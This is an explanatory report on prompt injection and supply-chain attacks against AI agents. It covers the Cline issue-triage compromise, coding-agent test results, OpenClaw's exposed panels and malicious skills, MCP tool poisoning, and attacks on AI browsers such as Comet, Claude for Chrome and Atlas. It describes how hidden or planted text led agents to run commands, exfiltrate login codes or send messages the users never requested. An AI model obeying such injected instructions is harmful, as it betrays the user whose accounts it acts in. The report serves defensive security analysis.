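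The advisory's low severity rating fits the program that users received but understates the access the attacker had gained, since the same token could have delivered malware to the same computers. The extension was also at risk. If the theft coincided with the nightly failures, the attacker may have held working tokens for the extension for about a week, until Cline replaced them on 9 February.

Bargury concludes that the attacker was probably a bug hunter giving a demonstration, because the payload was harmless and the same account had tried a day earlier to attack a test project that the software company New Relic had set up for people looking for flaws. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* notes that nobody has publicly confirmed exactly how the attacker stole the token. The recovered issue shows an attempted attack through the sorting agent, and the nightly failures suggest that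 somebody poisoned the cache, but the public evidence does not prove that the same person published version 2.3.0.

### Which change would have stopped it

Only one weakness in the chain depended on natural language. The others were problems that build pipelines can have without any AI.

| Weakness | Type | Change that would have prevented the release |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger's issue title could direct the agent | Prompt injection | Run the agent only on issues from trusted people |
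| The agent could run commands | Excess access | Let it only read issues and add labels |
| The sorting and release workflows shared a cache | Pipeline design | Build releases without the cache |
| Tokens for trial versions could publish full releases | Broad credentials | Publish trial versions as a separate package with its own token |
| Khan's report went unaddressed for 39 days | Slow response | Remove the workflow before 28 January |
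| The exposed npm token still worked after 9 February | Incomplete replacement of keys | Check that the old token no longer works |

Plate notes that Cline could also have stopped the release by setting npm to reject long-lived tokens. Cline had already set up trusted publishing, in which the pipeline proves its identity to npm with short-lived credentials, but npm still accepted the older tokens, so the stolen one could be used to publish.

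The best single change would have been removing the agent's ability to run commands and edit files, as Khan recommended. A misleading issue title could still have led the agent to apply a wrong label or post a foolish reply, but not to run the attacker's script, which every later step needed. Letting only trusted people trigger the agent would also have worked, but most issues that need sorting come from strangers. Replacing the token properly would have prevented this release, but the attacker would already have held the token for some time. Cline now describes its old arrangement as "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access". It has removed the AI workflows and says any future ones will be read-only.

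Tests by Isbarov and colleagues support this choice. Without any defence, nine attacks succeeded against automated reviews of proposed code changes. Restricting the agent's tools reduced the number to five, none of which stole credentials. Four made the agent overlook a security flaw in the code it was reviewing, and the fifth ran up the owner's bill. The restriction also stopped the agent from completing one of five legitimate tasks.

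Even a short list of permitted commands can include a dangerous one. eSecurity Planet's *Claude Code GitHub Actions Flaw Created Supply Chain Attack Risk* describes a later flaw in Claude Code Action, in which a crafted issue made the agent use approved commands to expose secrets. Anthropic rated its severity 7.8 out of 10 and said attackers had exploited some variants before disclosure. An agent without tools can also be a risk if a later script uses its answer without checking it. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (2026), which examined 1,033 AI-assisted actions, calls this pattern "Prompt-to-Script".

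AI was only one possible way in. The New Relic attempt used an ordinary programming flaw, in which a workflow ran part of a branch's name as a command. But Khan argues that agents with broad access make pipelines easier to enter. Previously an attacker would usually have needed to contribute code, take over a maintainer's account or find a flaw in the pipeline itself, whereas a sentence in a bug report was enough to start the attack at Cline.

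### Similar flaws in other pipelines

After the Cline incident, other projects also let agents with privileged access read issues posted by the public. *GitLost* describes a flaw in GitHub's own Agentic Workflows that Levi and colleagues at the security company Noma found in mid-2026. An outsider could post an issue in an organisation's public project and make the agent reveal data from its private projects.

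In November, Worty and Madder (2026) described an attack chain at OpenAI much like the one at Cline, in *Backdooring the next release of Codex through GitHub Action pipeline exploit chaining*. It started with the agent that labelled issues for Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant. After escaping the agent's restricted environment, the researchers used the shared cache to work towards the credentials for publishing Codex on npm. The restricted environment was a barrier that Cline lacked, but once past it the researchers could use the same conventional weakness.

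### What tests of coding agents found

For *GitInject*, Isbarov and colleagues ran eleven attacks in real GitHub workflows, using their own temporary projects. They tested workflows built on Claude, Codex, Google's Gemini and Cline, and repeated each attack five times. Each of the four was vulnerable to at least one serious attack. In Cline's workflow, anyone could start the agent with a comment, and instructions in an issue made it list the owner's private projects.

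The attacks' success depended heavily on where the instructions appeared. Six of nine models resisted every attack placed in an issue or in the description of a proposed code change. But a proposed change can include a file such as CLAUDE.md, where projects keep instructions for AI agents. The pipeline loaded this file as though the project's owner had written it, and seven of the nine models followed both attacks the researchers tried there. A request for Gemini's secret key failed all five times when placed in the description but succeeded all five times when placed in the file.

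Simulated tests can miss such attacks because they leave out details of the real pipeline. Isbarov and colleagues checked three simulators against 14 attacks that had worked in live runs. The best, AgentDojo, missed ten, and the other two missed all 14.

The models' resistance to attacks in issues seems to conflict with Khan's test, in which Claude installed the attacker's package every time. One explanation is that *GitInject* mostly asked for secrets or for approval of bad code, while Khan's title asked for what looked like a routine setup step. *CARI* (2026), which injected instructions while coding agents were running, found a similar difference. Attacks that changed file permissions or added a login key never succeeded against Codex or Claude Code, but attacks that installed an untrusted package succeeded in at least 93.3 per cent of attempts. The model's ability to spot an obvious theft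 would therefore not have been a dependable safeguard for Cline.

Two other tests put the attack in project files. *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* (2026) used 314 poisoned rule files, which tell an assistant how to write code for a project. *Beyond the Payload* (2026) poisoned either a configuration file or a test file and varied the wording of the user's request.

In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) started from real attacks instead. They searched 142.7 million GitHub issues, proposed changes and comments for hidden text and found 43 attacks, 17 of them aimed at issue-sorting agents. Their search would have missed the attack on Cline, which was in a visible title. They then tested the 43 attacks on five current models with simulated tools, allowing each model one response per attack.

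| Test | Products or models | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* | Cursor 1.2.2 and GitHub Copilot 1.102 | 41 to 84% |
| *Beyond the Payload*, ordinary request, configuration file / test file | Codex with GPT-5.4 | 31.0% / 51.3% |
| | Codex with GPT-5.5 | 25.0% / 45.0% |
| | OpenCode with GPT-5.4 | 17.1% / 11.8% |
| | Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 | 5.6% / 12.5% |
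| *CARI* | Codex with GPT-5.4-mini | 61.3% |
| | Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 | 58.7% |
| Nakibly and Babo | GPT-5.6 Luna | 19% |
| | GPT-5.6 Terra; Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 | 0% |

These rates come from different attacks, so a lower rate in one test does not show that a product is safer than one measured in another test. Comparisons within a test are more useful. In *Beyond the Payload*, moving Codex from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 lowered both rates by about six percentage points, but each figure comes from only about 40 runs, so the drop could easily be chance. On another task the newer model did worse, at 17.5 per cent against 10 per cent for GPT-5.4. The software around the model mattered more. With GPT-5.4 in both products, the test-file attack succeeded more than four times as often in Codex as in OpenCode.

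*GitInject* found clearer improvement in some newer models. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 resisted both attacks in instruction files, while older models from the same companies followed them. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most capable Gemini model in the test, followed both. Five runs per attack are too few to establish safety, because an attack that fails all five times could still have a true success rate as high as 43 per cent.

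The zeros in Nakibly and Babo's results are encouraging, but the researchers replayed existing attacks without adapting them to the newer models. Resisting the attacks also left legitimate work undone, because Opus 5.5 returned no answer to 22 of the 43 items. GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest and fastest of the five, followed eight attacks, seven of them aimed at agents that sort issues. Small, fast models are a natural choice for that job, because the agent has to run on every new issue.

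## OpenClaw: a personal agent that spread before it was secured

OpenClaw, the program that the unauthorised Cline release installed, is a personal AI agent that anyone can download and run for free. Its owner sends it requests through a chat app such as WhatsApp or Slack, and it carries them out using the owner's computer and online accounts. The Austrian developer Peter Steinberger released it in November 2025. By early February 2026, security companies scanning the internet could find tens of thousands of copies that strangers could connect to.

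Steinberger first called the program WhatsApp Relay, then Clawdbot. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* reports that he renamed it Moltbot on 27 January after Anthropic raised trademark concerns. Willison published an extract from the project's history that dates the name OpenClaw to 30 January. By then the program was famous. *OpenClaw (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*, which Cruz wrote for the security company Bitsight, quotes Steinberger's count of more than 100,000 stars (a kind of bookmark) on GitHub and two million visitors in one week. These figures measure interest, and nobody has a reliable count of users. Steinberger warned that "Most non-techies should not install this."

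### What owners handed over

OpenClaw can run commands, read and change files, and send messages. Many owners also connect it to their mail, calendar, code or smart home. If it controls a browser where the owner is logged in to websites, it can use those accounts too.

The project's security page from January 2026 told owners to assume that the model could be manipulated, and to limit who could talk to it and what it could touch. It described two early tests that used messages requiring no technical skill to write. On the first day, a friendly tester asked the agent to list everything in its home directory, and the agent posted the whole list in a group chat. Another tester told the agent that Steinberger might be lying to it and invited it to look for clues on the hard drive.

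Some of the default settings were cautious even then. A stranger who messaged the agent received a pairing code, and the agent ignored the message until the owner approved the sender. The setup program also created an access token, but if the owner skipped that step or removed the token, any other program on the same computer could access the agent and change its settings. *SecurityScorecard STRIKE Report Analysis (Feb 2026)* (2026), an unsigned review on GitHub, lists a fix in version 2026.1.20 for what appears to be the same gap.

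OpenClaw's default for running commands seems to have become less strict. According to the same review, the agent asked for a person's confirmation by default in February. By May, the manual page *Exec approvals* stated that commands on the owner's own machine ran without approval prompts unless the owner tightened the rules. An earlier copy of the page called this "now the default", which also points to a change. The current manual keeps this default, although commands meant for a sandbox, an isolated area of the computer, start out blocked. The project calls running without prompts "YOLO mode", after "you only live once". Under these defaults, a stranger has some trouble reaching the agent, but a web page or email that deceives the agent can make it run a command without the owner's approval.

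### How researchers counted exposed installations

OpenClaw has a control panel that the owner opens in a browser. In an ordinary installation, the panel accepts connections only from the same computer. But many people rented a server for their agent so that they could reach it from anywhere. According to Cruz, these owners tended to change a setting so that the panel accepted outside connections, and then got an error message because OpenClaw treated only local connections as secure. One workaround was to switch off the check on the connecting device. Another was to install a reverse proxy, a second program that received outside connections and passed them on from within the machine. With the proxy in place, OpenClaw treated every connection as local and, in the worst case, required no password.

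Three companies searched for such panels. Censys looked for web pages whose title contained one of OpenClaw's two older names. It found 21,639 on 31 January, up from about 1,000 less than a week before. Bitsight scanned the whole internet every day from 27 January to 8 February, checking only the port (a numbered connection point) that OpenClaw uses by default. SecurityScorecard recognised the panels by the small icon that appears in a browser tab, and also searched security certificates and domain records. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* gives SecurityScorecard's first result as 40,214 installations on 28,663 internet addresses. Two later figures come from longform.social, which compared the counts.

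| Who counted | When | Installations found |
|---|---|---|
| Censys | 31 January 2026 | 21,639 |
| Bitsight | 27 January to 8 February | More than 30,000, added up over the period |
| SecurityScorecard | Published 9 February | 40,214 |
| SecurityScorecard | Later figure for February | 135,000 |
| Censys | 31 March | 63,070 |

The totals differ partly because of growth and partly because the companies used different methods. Bitsight's total includes machines that had already gone offline but leaves out any on a different port. Censys's January search would have missed panels that already carried the name OpenClaw. Two companies produced the figures of 135,000 and 63,070 in different ways, so the fall from one to the other is not evidence that owners were closing their panels.

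Most of the exposed panels that Censys saw still required a token. When Cruz tested this protection, OpenClaw accepted the single letter "a" as a password. SecurityScorecard's estimates of the share of installations an attacker could exploit vary widely. Infosecurity Magazine reported 63 per cent, while SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* gave 35.4 per cent the same week. The company also linked 549 of the installations to earlier breaches, though this does not mean that OpenClaw caused them.

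The unsigned GitHub review disputes SecurityScorecard's claim that OpenClaw accepts connections from everywhere "out of the box". The review is right about the ordinary installation, but the version for Docker, a popular way of running programs on servers, did accept outside connections by default, and OpenClaw's current security documentation confirms that container images still do. The review accepts SecurityScorecard's finding that 78 per cent of the panels carried one of the older names. Their owners had probably missed at least some of January's security fixes, including one for a flaw that let an attacker take over the machine after a single click.

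Attackers noticed the panels too. Cruz quotes researchers who set up a decoy on OpenClaw's usual port and saw the first probes within minutes. Some visitors tried prompt injection. The more sophisticated ones ignored the model and attacked the control software, trying to get around the login and run commands. When a panel is exposed, a conventional break-in can be a more direct way than prompt injection to get at everything the agent can reach.

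### Add-ons that an agent reads and obeys

Even an owner who keeps the panel private can let an attacker in by installing an add-on. OpenClaw's add-ons are called skills, and its marketplace for them is ClawHub. The simplest skill is a text file, SKILL.md, that explains in ordinary language how to do a job, such as tracking share prices, and which commands to run. Some skills also include scripts. In early February, anyone with this file and a GitHub account at least a week old could publish a skill.

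SKILL.md documents a skill for people browsing the marketplace, but an agent also reads it as instructions. If the file says to install a helper program first, the agent can do so in the same run, whereas a person reading an ordinary software manual would have to decide to install it. Snyk (2026), a company that sells security tools for developers, found malicious skills that exploited this. Their "prerequisites" included an instruction for the agent to download a program in a password-protected archive, which antivirus scanners cannot look inside.

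*ClawGuard* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains why a model struggles to spot such a step. A command looks out of place in a web page, which is supposed to contain information, but a skill is supposed to contain commands, so one more does not stand out unless somebody compares it with what the user wanted. The paper's tests of five models fit this explanation. Without added defences, the models resisted at least 92.78 per cent of attacks hidden in web pages and local files, but on average only 56.67 per cent of attacks hidden in skills. The researchers' own defence, also called ClawGuard, checks each action against rules that the user has confirmed. It raised the figure for skills to 86.67 per cent, so more than one attack in eight still succeeded. *GitInject* similarly found that models that ignored commands in bug reports followed them in a project's instruction files.

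### What the audits counted as a flaw

On 5 February 2026 Snyk published an audit of 3,984 skills from ClawHub and skills.sh. Its scanner combined fixed rules with several models, and people checked hundreds of the results. Snyk found at least one flaw in 1,467 skills (36.82 per cent) and at least one critical flaw in 534 (13.4 per cent). Its reviewers confirmed that 76 skills were malicious.

Snyk's scanner detected prompt injection in 2.6 per cent of ClawHub's skills, but Snyk gave the figure as 36 per cent in its headline. It also reported "1467 Malicious Payloads" there, although that number counts skills with flaws of any kind and severity.

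| What Snyk counted | Severity | All ClawHub skills | Confirmed malicious skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden or deceptive instructions | Critical | 2.6% | 91% |
| Malicious code | Critical | 5.3% | 100% |
| Suspicious downloads | Critical | 10.9% | 100% |
| Careless handling of passwords or keys | High | 7.1% | 63% |
| Passwords or keys written into the skill | High | 10.9% | 32% |
| Reading content from outside | Medium | 17.7% | 54% |
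| Loading code or instructions from elsewhere at run time | Medium | 2.9% | 21% |
| Direct access to money | Medium | 8.7% | 10% |

The most common "flaw" is reading outside content. This creates a risk of injection, but a skill that looks things up on the web has to do it, so the skill's author may have done nothing wrong. The same is true of a trading skill with access to a trading account. The critical categories are a better guide to danger, though they also cover more than proven attacks. The scanner flagged malicious code in about 210 skills, nearly three times as many as reviewers confirmed.

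Snyk reports that its scanner's critical checks caught 90 to 100 per cent of the confirmed malicious skills and raised no alarm on the 100 most popular skills at skills.sh. The result for popular skills is useful, but the detection rate may be partly circular, since Snyk used automated scanning to find malicious skills in the first place, and a skill that the scanner missed was unlikely to reach a reviewer.

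Other audits found different rates of flawed skills but similar rates of malicious ones. eSecurity Planet's *Over 41% of Popular OpenClaw Skills Found to Contain Security Vulnerabilities* reports that the company ClawSecure rated 30.6 per cent of more than 2,890 skills as having a high or critical flaw. *ClawdPwned*, which examined 2,556 skills against a standard list of AI risks, identified 49 as likely malicious, or 1.9 per cent, the same share as Snyk's 76. The samples probably overlap, and Snyk counted each renamed copy of a malicious skill separately, so this share is a poor guide to the number of attackers. Snyk linked a single account to more than 40 skills built on one pattern.

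These counts also don't show how many people installed a malicious skill and lost something. But the problem continued after the first alarm. *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported the larger number in November.

ClawHub now checks new skills with VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service. It first compares each skill with known files. If the skill is new, VirusTotal uses a language model to assess what its text and scripts would do. ClawHub automatically approves harmless skills, adds a warning to suspicious ones and blocks downloads of malicious ones. VirusTotal rescans every active skill daily. OpenClaw's maintainers acknowledged that the scanning was "not a silver bullet", because a harmful request in plain language matches no virus signature. A skill can also fetch its instructions from an outside server each time it runs,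 and the server's owner can change them after the skill passes its scan. But all the malicious skills Snyk confirmed also contained malicious code, which conventional scanners are designed to look for.

### When one tool's description redirects another

The risk from skills is a recent version of one that the security company Invariant Labs demonstrated in April 2025 with the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Invariant connected an agent to a genuine WhatsApp tool and an attacker's tool. The description of the attacker's tool included instructions for using the WhatsApp tool, and the agent followed them, sending the user's message history to the attacker's number.

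The WhatsApp tool worked as designed, so inspecting it would have revealed no problem. The attacker's tool did not need its own access to WhatsApp, because its description was in the same context as the tool that had access.

Trail of Bits, another security company, calls this kind of attack "line jumping" because a tool's description can take effect before anyone uses the tool. In 2025 it released a program that sits between a model and its MCP tools to guard against such attacks. Later models were still vulnerable. In the tests by Zhao and colleagues, undefended models resisted 62.10 per cent of attacks using one set of poisoned MCP tools and 75.86 per cent using another. Snyk's scanner for skills grew out of Invariant's scanner for MCP tools, a sign that the two problems are similar.

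### Moltbook and software written by AI

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, opened on 27 January 2026, during OpenClaw's busiest week. Agents posted and replied to one another on pages modelled on Reddit, and Fortune (2026) reported that the site had about 770,000 agents by early February. Any post might reach an agent with access to someone's email and files, so the site was a natural place to try prompt injection.

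Tenable's *Undercover on Moltbook* describes a researcher's posts asking agents for details of their computers or telling them to run a command. The researcher had "minimal success", though some agents gave away information. It was also hard to tell which accounts belonged to agents, since people and spam programs could pose as them.

The site's most serious known failure was a database that outsiders could open directly, not an attack written in ordinary language. The site's founder had used AI to write the software, and the database was open because nobody had set rules for who could read or change which records. The records included the keys that agents used to log in, so an intruder could have posted as any of them.

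Developers left databases open in this way long before AI wrote code, but now someone can launch a popular service without learning that such a setting exists. Moltbook is only one case, so we can't tell from it whether AI makes this mistake more often than people do.

In GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it*, the maintainers say that a good proportion of the first-time contributions they accepted came from people who were not developers. Some had an agent write the change and then finished it with a maintainer's help. In September 2026, ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* summarised a review of the project by Trail of Bits, which used AI to help find flaws and confirmed 24 vulnerabilities: two of high severity, 16 medium and six low. Several arose because permissions did not always carry over correctly from one step of a task to the next,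 or because the program sometimes checked one thing and then acted on another. Such errors in how the parts of a system fit together are easy to miss when reading a single contribution. However, without a comparable program written by people, the count cannot show that AI caused the vulnerabilities.

A coding agent can create a security problem even when the code it writes is sound. The Hacker News' *Claude Code's “Don't Ask Again” File Exposes Passwords and Keys* (2026) reports that Claude Code saves the commands a user has approved, including any password typed into them. The security company Apiiro found 2,539 passwords and keys exposed this way across 1,994 public GitHub projects.

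### What the maintainers changed

The maintainers repaired flaws quickly once the program was popular. By the end of January they had fixed five publicly catalogued ones and removed the option to run the control panel without a password or token. They then made the researcher Jamieson O'Reilly their security adviser. He had discussed the program's flaws in 404 Media's *Silicon Valley's Favorite New AI Agent Has Serious Security Flaws*, arguing that better permissions and isolation could contain the damage from an attack, but that some trade-off between capability and risk would always remain. The project also fixed all the actionable findings of the Trail of Bits audit. These fixes protect only owners who install them, and the February scans suggest that many did not.

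The maintainers have been slower to restrict what the agent may do by default. Version 2.0, released in August 2026, made installation easier and added a sandbox for untrusted code, but left the sandbox switched off, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026). The release also added a password and key store that does not encrypt its contents on disk.

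OpenClaw's *Safer Than YOLO* describes a middle course for commands, similar to one that OpenAI already offered in Codex. Commands on an approved list run at once. A second model examines any other command and may allow it once if the risk looks low. If the second model's assessment is uncertain, or if the command contains text meant to influence the decision, the request goes to a person. The owner has to switch this mode on. The maintainers said they might make it the default for more users if it proved useful, but added, "We are not changing the default today."

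## AI browsers that act with their user's logins

Several large AI companies now offer agents that work in a logged-in browser, a setup some OpenClaw owners built for themselves. An AI browser, or agentic browser, has an assistant that can read pages, click and type for the user. Perplexity, an AI search company, makes one called Comet, and OpenAI launched ChatGPT Atlas in October 2025. Google has built an agent into Chrome, and Anthropic's Claude for Chrome is an extension, an add-on for an existing browser. These agents can usually work in accounts where the user is already logged in, so they can reach mail or office files without needing a password.

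### Why browsers keep websites apart

When someone logs in to a mail site, the site gives their browser a small piece of data called a cookie. The browser sends the cookie back with later requests, and the site treats those requests as coming from the user. Without a further safeguard, a page in another tab could use the browser to fetch the user's inbox and read its contents.

Under the same-origin policy, a script from one origin generally cannot read data from another unless the other site permits it. An origin is the combination of protocol, domain name and port in a web address, so a mail site and a shopping site have different origins.

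The policy restricts scripts but not people, who can read a code in their mail and type it into another site. Borah (2026), in *Top 6 Claude in Chrome Security Risks to Model*, argues that it depends on a human deciding what crosses between sites. In an AI browser, the agent can make that decision. A hostile page that can't read the user's mail may still get the agent to open it and carry the contents elsewhere. Each step looks like ordinary browsing, and the policy does not block it.

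SecurityWeek compares this with cross-site request forgery, an older attack in which a malicious page makes the browser send a request to a site where the user is logged in. The same-origin policy normally prevents the malicious page from reading the reply, but an agent can read it and use it to choose its next step.

Researchers at the University of Washington studied seven popular AI browsers and found that four let attackers bypass the same-origin policy. They demonstrated an attack on Atlas in which a website stole information from another site embedded in it.

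### Comet: instructions hidden in a comment

Brave, which makes a competing browser and was developing its own agent, found a serious flaw in Comet in July 2025. *Agentic Browser Security*, by Chaikin and Sahib, describes a demonstration that used a Reddit comment with instructions behind a spoiler tag, which hides text until the reader clicks on it. When a user asked Comet to summarise the page, the browser passed part of the page to the model without separating it from the user's request, and the model followed the hidden instructions.

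The user had asked only for a summary, but the agent opened their Perplexity account page and read their email address. It then went to Perplexity's address with an extra dot after the domain name, which made it a separate site where the existing login did not apply, and requested a one-time login code. The agent opened Gmail, where the user was already logged in, and read the code. It then posted the email address and the code as a reply to the Reddit comment, giving the attacker what they needed to take over the Perplexity account.

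The same-origin policy did not block the attack because no script on Reddit read anything from Gmail. The attacker did not need to control Reddit, because anyone with an account can post a comment.

Brave reported the flaw on 25 July. Perplexity released a fix two days later, but Brave found it incomplete the next day. The flaw appeared to be fixed on 13 August, and Brave published its findings a week later. Later tests showed that Perplexity had still not fully stopped this kind of attack, and Brave reported it again.

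### Claude for Chrome: a click that nobody made

In July 2026 the security company Manifold Security reported a flaw in Claude for Chrome that also let an outsider use the agent's access, but without having to mislead the model. According to The Hacker News (2026), the extension had nine built-in tasks that a web page could start. Three were practice tasks for new users, three worked with the delivery service DoorDash, the sales system Salesforce and the property site Zillow, and three read the user's Gmail, calendar, and latest Google document with its comments. The extension started a task when it detected a click on a particular button on claude.ai, Anthropic's website for Claude.

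Browsers use a property called `isTrusted` to record whether a click came from the user or a script, but Claude for Chrome did not check it. Another extension that could run code on claude.ai could therefore create the button, choose one of the nine tasks and click the button itself. Manifold demonstrated this with six lines of code. The flaw was in Claude for Chrome itself, so the attack worked whichever Claude model the user had selected. Manifold proposed a one-line fix that would reject clicks made by scripts.

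The attack is better described as a confused deputy attack, because the extension used its privileges for a caller who lacked them. Manifold classified it as indirect prompt injection, which stretches the term, since Anthropic wrote the prompts and the attacker could only choose which one to run.

| | Comet | Claude for Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker needs | A way to put text on a page the user visits | Another extension in the user's browser that can run code on claude.ai |
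| What the user has to do | Ask for a summary while logged in to the targeted accounts | By default, approve the task; in "Act without asking" mode, nothing further |
| What the attacker can request | Anything the agent's tools allow | One of nine built-in tasks |
| Severity | Brave gave no score | 7.7 out of 10 by default; 9.6 in "Act without asking" mode |

An extension needed access to claude.ai to exploit the Claude flaw. Some news reports made the flaw sound easier to exploit, including Constantin (2026), who wrote in *AI agent security* that any extension a user installed could hijack Claude. An extension with that access could already do some damage, such as reading conversations with Claude, but the flaw could extend its reach to Gmail, Google Docs and the calendar. The Hacker News describes how an extension could start tasks in these services, but doesn't describe any way for the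 results to reach the attacker. The software company Hexnode (2026) found no public reports of real attacks as of 16 July.

Manifold had reported the flaw on 21 May. Anthropic acknowledged it the next day, then closed the report because it was already tracking the underlying problem under an earlier report, ClaudeBleed. In April, the security company LayerX had found that an extension with no special permissions could send Claude any instruction, because Claude for Chrome trusted messages from claude.ai without checking which script had sent them. Anthropic responded in May by limiting outside scripts to the nine tasks, which was an improvement because an attacker could no longer write the instructions.

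The forged click still worked in version 1.0.80 on 7 July, eight releases after the one Manifold had first tested. The Hacker News examined the code and confirmed this. Anthropic had released no patch by 14 July. In September, Borah described ClaudeBleed as closed but did not name a version that fully fixed it.

Manifold also found that a setting in the address of Claude's side panel could turn off the approval step. Only the extension could create such an address, so an attacker would have needed another flaw to use it. Anthropic closed this report too, saying the extension used the setting only for tasks the user had already told it to run unattended.

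A conventional software flaw can also let an attacker write the agent's instructions. Borah describes ShadowPrompt, a vulnerability disclosed in March 2026 that let any website send prompts to Claude for Chrome as if the user had typed them. The extension trusted every subdomain of claude.ai, and one of them hosted an outside company's CAPTCHA (a test to check that a visitor is human) with a cross-site scripting flaw. Anthropic fixed ShadowPrompt in version 1.0.41.

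### What the browser makers changed

After the Comet test, Chaikin and Sahib proposed that browsers separate the user's instructions from page content, check the agent's actions against the user's request, ask the user before sensitive steps, and keep agentic browsing apart from ordinary browsing. Sahib says in *Prompt injections in agentic browsers* that OpenAI adopted several of Brave's recommendations in Atlas.

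Google's design for Chrome comes closest to rebuilding the boundary between sites. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, describes a separate component that decides which origins are relevant to each task. The agent may read pages from all of these origins but may click and type on only some of them. The component doesn't see untrusted page content, so a hostile page cannot influence it directly.

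A separate model, the User Alignment Critic, then checks each action the agent proposes. It receives a description of the action but not the web page, and rejects actions that do not serve the user's goal. Chrome also restricts web addresses written by the agent's model to known public ones, because an address can carry stolen data, as one did in EchoLeak.

These measures suit the Comet attack well, since summarising a Reddit page does not require opening Gmail. Protection is harder when the task requires both hostile text and private data, such as answering unread mail. A checking model of this kind would also not help against a forged click, because it would treat the forged task as the user's goal. Google's first version was simpler than the full design, tracking only the sites where the agent could both read and act, without a separate list of sites it could only read.

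OpenAI focused on finding attacks before outsiders do. Its *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a language model trained to attack the browser agent. The attacking model proposes an injection, and a simulator shows how the agent would respond, including its private reasoning. The attacking model uses this to revise the injection several times before settling on a final version. Through reinforcement learning, it learns from which attacks succeed.

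Some of the resulting attacks led the agent through tens or hundreds of steps, and some used strategies that OpenAI's human testers had not found. In one example, a user with a malicious email in their inbox asked the agent for an out-of-office reply. The agent read the email and sent the user's resignation to their chief executive instead. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent to resist these attacks and gave it to all Atlas users. The company did not publish success rates from before and after the training.

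The companies also ask the user to approve some actions. Atlas asks before sending an email or completing a purchase. Chrome asks before the agent visits a banking or medical site on a fixed list, or signs in with a saved password. It also tries to ask before purchases and messages, though this partly depends on a model recognising the situation. In its stricter mode, Claude for Chrome proposes a plan with a list of sites and waits for approval. Borah reports, however, that in one test it then visited a site outside the plan. Users who receive many requests may stop reading them carefully.

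Removing an agent's access avoids the need for a decision at each step. Atlas had a logged-out mode, in which the agent worked without the user's accounts. OpenAI recommended this mode for any task that did not need them. Atlas also had a "Watch Mode", which Fortune (2025) describes as a way to keep users aware and in control while the agent worked on sensitive sites. Claude for Chrome blocks financial, adult and cryptocurrency sites. Borah considers Anthropic's defences soft boundaries because they rely on the model following them.

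In March 2026 the security company Zenity (2026) reported another set of flaws in Perplexity's Comet. Malicious content in a calendar invitation, for example, could make Comet's agent read files on the user's computer and steal credentials, including from the password manager 1Password. Perplexity appears to have added firmer limits after the disclosure, which Expert Insights' *Perplexity Comet Flaws Let Attackers Hijack AI Browser, Access Password Vaults* (2026) describes as "hard boundaries".

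None of these companies has claimed that its defences are complete. OpenAI wrote that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and compared it to online scams. Parker describes Chrome's planning model as "inherently vulnerable" because it reads untrusted pages, and says the classifier that scans for injections cannot catch everything. When Anthropic introduced Claude for Chrome as a limited trial in August 2025, it said that browser agents needed stronger safeguards. Willison (2025), in *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, credited the company for writing mostly about the risks, but two days earlier he had called the whole idea of an agentic browser extension "fatally flawed". Anthropic has since opened the extension to all paying subscribers, though it is still in beta.

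Zenity Labs' *Grand Theft Atlas*, published in August 2026, calls Atlas the most hardened AI browser the company's researchers had tested. Atlas could not access the computer's files, blocked certain pages and asked for confirmation before sensitive actions. The researchers still took control of its agent with a comment under a popular post on X. In one demonstration, the user asked Atlas to sign them up for a newsletter mentioned in the post. The comment sent the agent to an attacker's page, and the agent then opened WhatsApp and sent phishing messages to all the user's contacts. In another, the agent placed an Amazon order for delivery to the attacker, although Atlas was meant to be blocked from completing purchases.

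Both attacks relied on the user being logged in to their accounts, so logged-out mode should have prevented them. Claude for Chrome was vulnerable too. Borah reports that a single request to summarise an inbox exposed the user's Gmail and Google Drive and let the attacker take over their Slack, X and Claude accounts.

Zenity, which sells security for AI agents and chose its own examples, says some vendors patched the flaws quickly while others considered the behaviour intended. In *PleaseFix*, a talk on this research, Bargury (2026) calls the weaknesses "design choices, not vulnerabilities". The attacks exploit the same ability that lets an agent act across sites for its user.

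### Whether to block AI browsers

In December 2025 analysts at the research company Gartner said that security chiefs "must block all AI browsers in the foreseeable future", according to TechNewsWorld's *Gartner Recommends Avoiding AI Browsers*. Thurrott's *Gartner* reports that the advice covered browsers that have an AI sidebar and can act on their own.

Some of Gartner's concerns did not involve attackers. Infosecurity Magazine's *Gartner Calls For Pause on AI Browser Use* reports that an agent might make an expensive mistake when buying something, or an employee might have it complete their cybersecurity training. The sidebar can also send whatever the employee is viewing to the company that runs the AI service.

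Despite its title, Briefly's *Block all AI browsers for the foreseeable future* allowed organisations to assess the AI service behind a browser and approve it if they found the risk acceptable. They should then warn employees to keep highly sensitive data out of the open tab while using the sidebar.

Critics argued that a ban would miss most of the risk. Security Boulevard's *Gartner's AI Browser Ban* (2025) points out that Slack, Zoom, Google Workspace and Salesforce already include agents, and few companies could ban them all. Palo Alto Networks' *Prisma Browser* adds that blocking Comet or Atlas may be simple, but blocking Chrome is much harder. Palo Alto Networks benefits from this argument because it sells a managed browser, which lets an employer control what employees and AI agents can do. It also found a flaw that let an extension hijack Chrome's Gemini sidebar, so browsers that companies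 already allow can have similar weaknesses.

These are good reasons not to rely on a ban alone, but they do not show that managed AI browsers are safe. An organisation that cannot block every agent can still reduce its exposure by blocking some.

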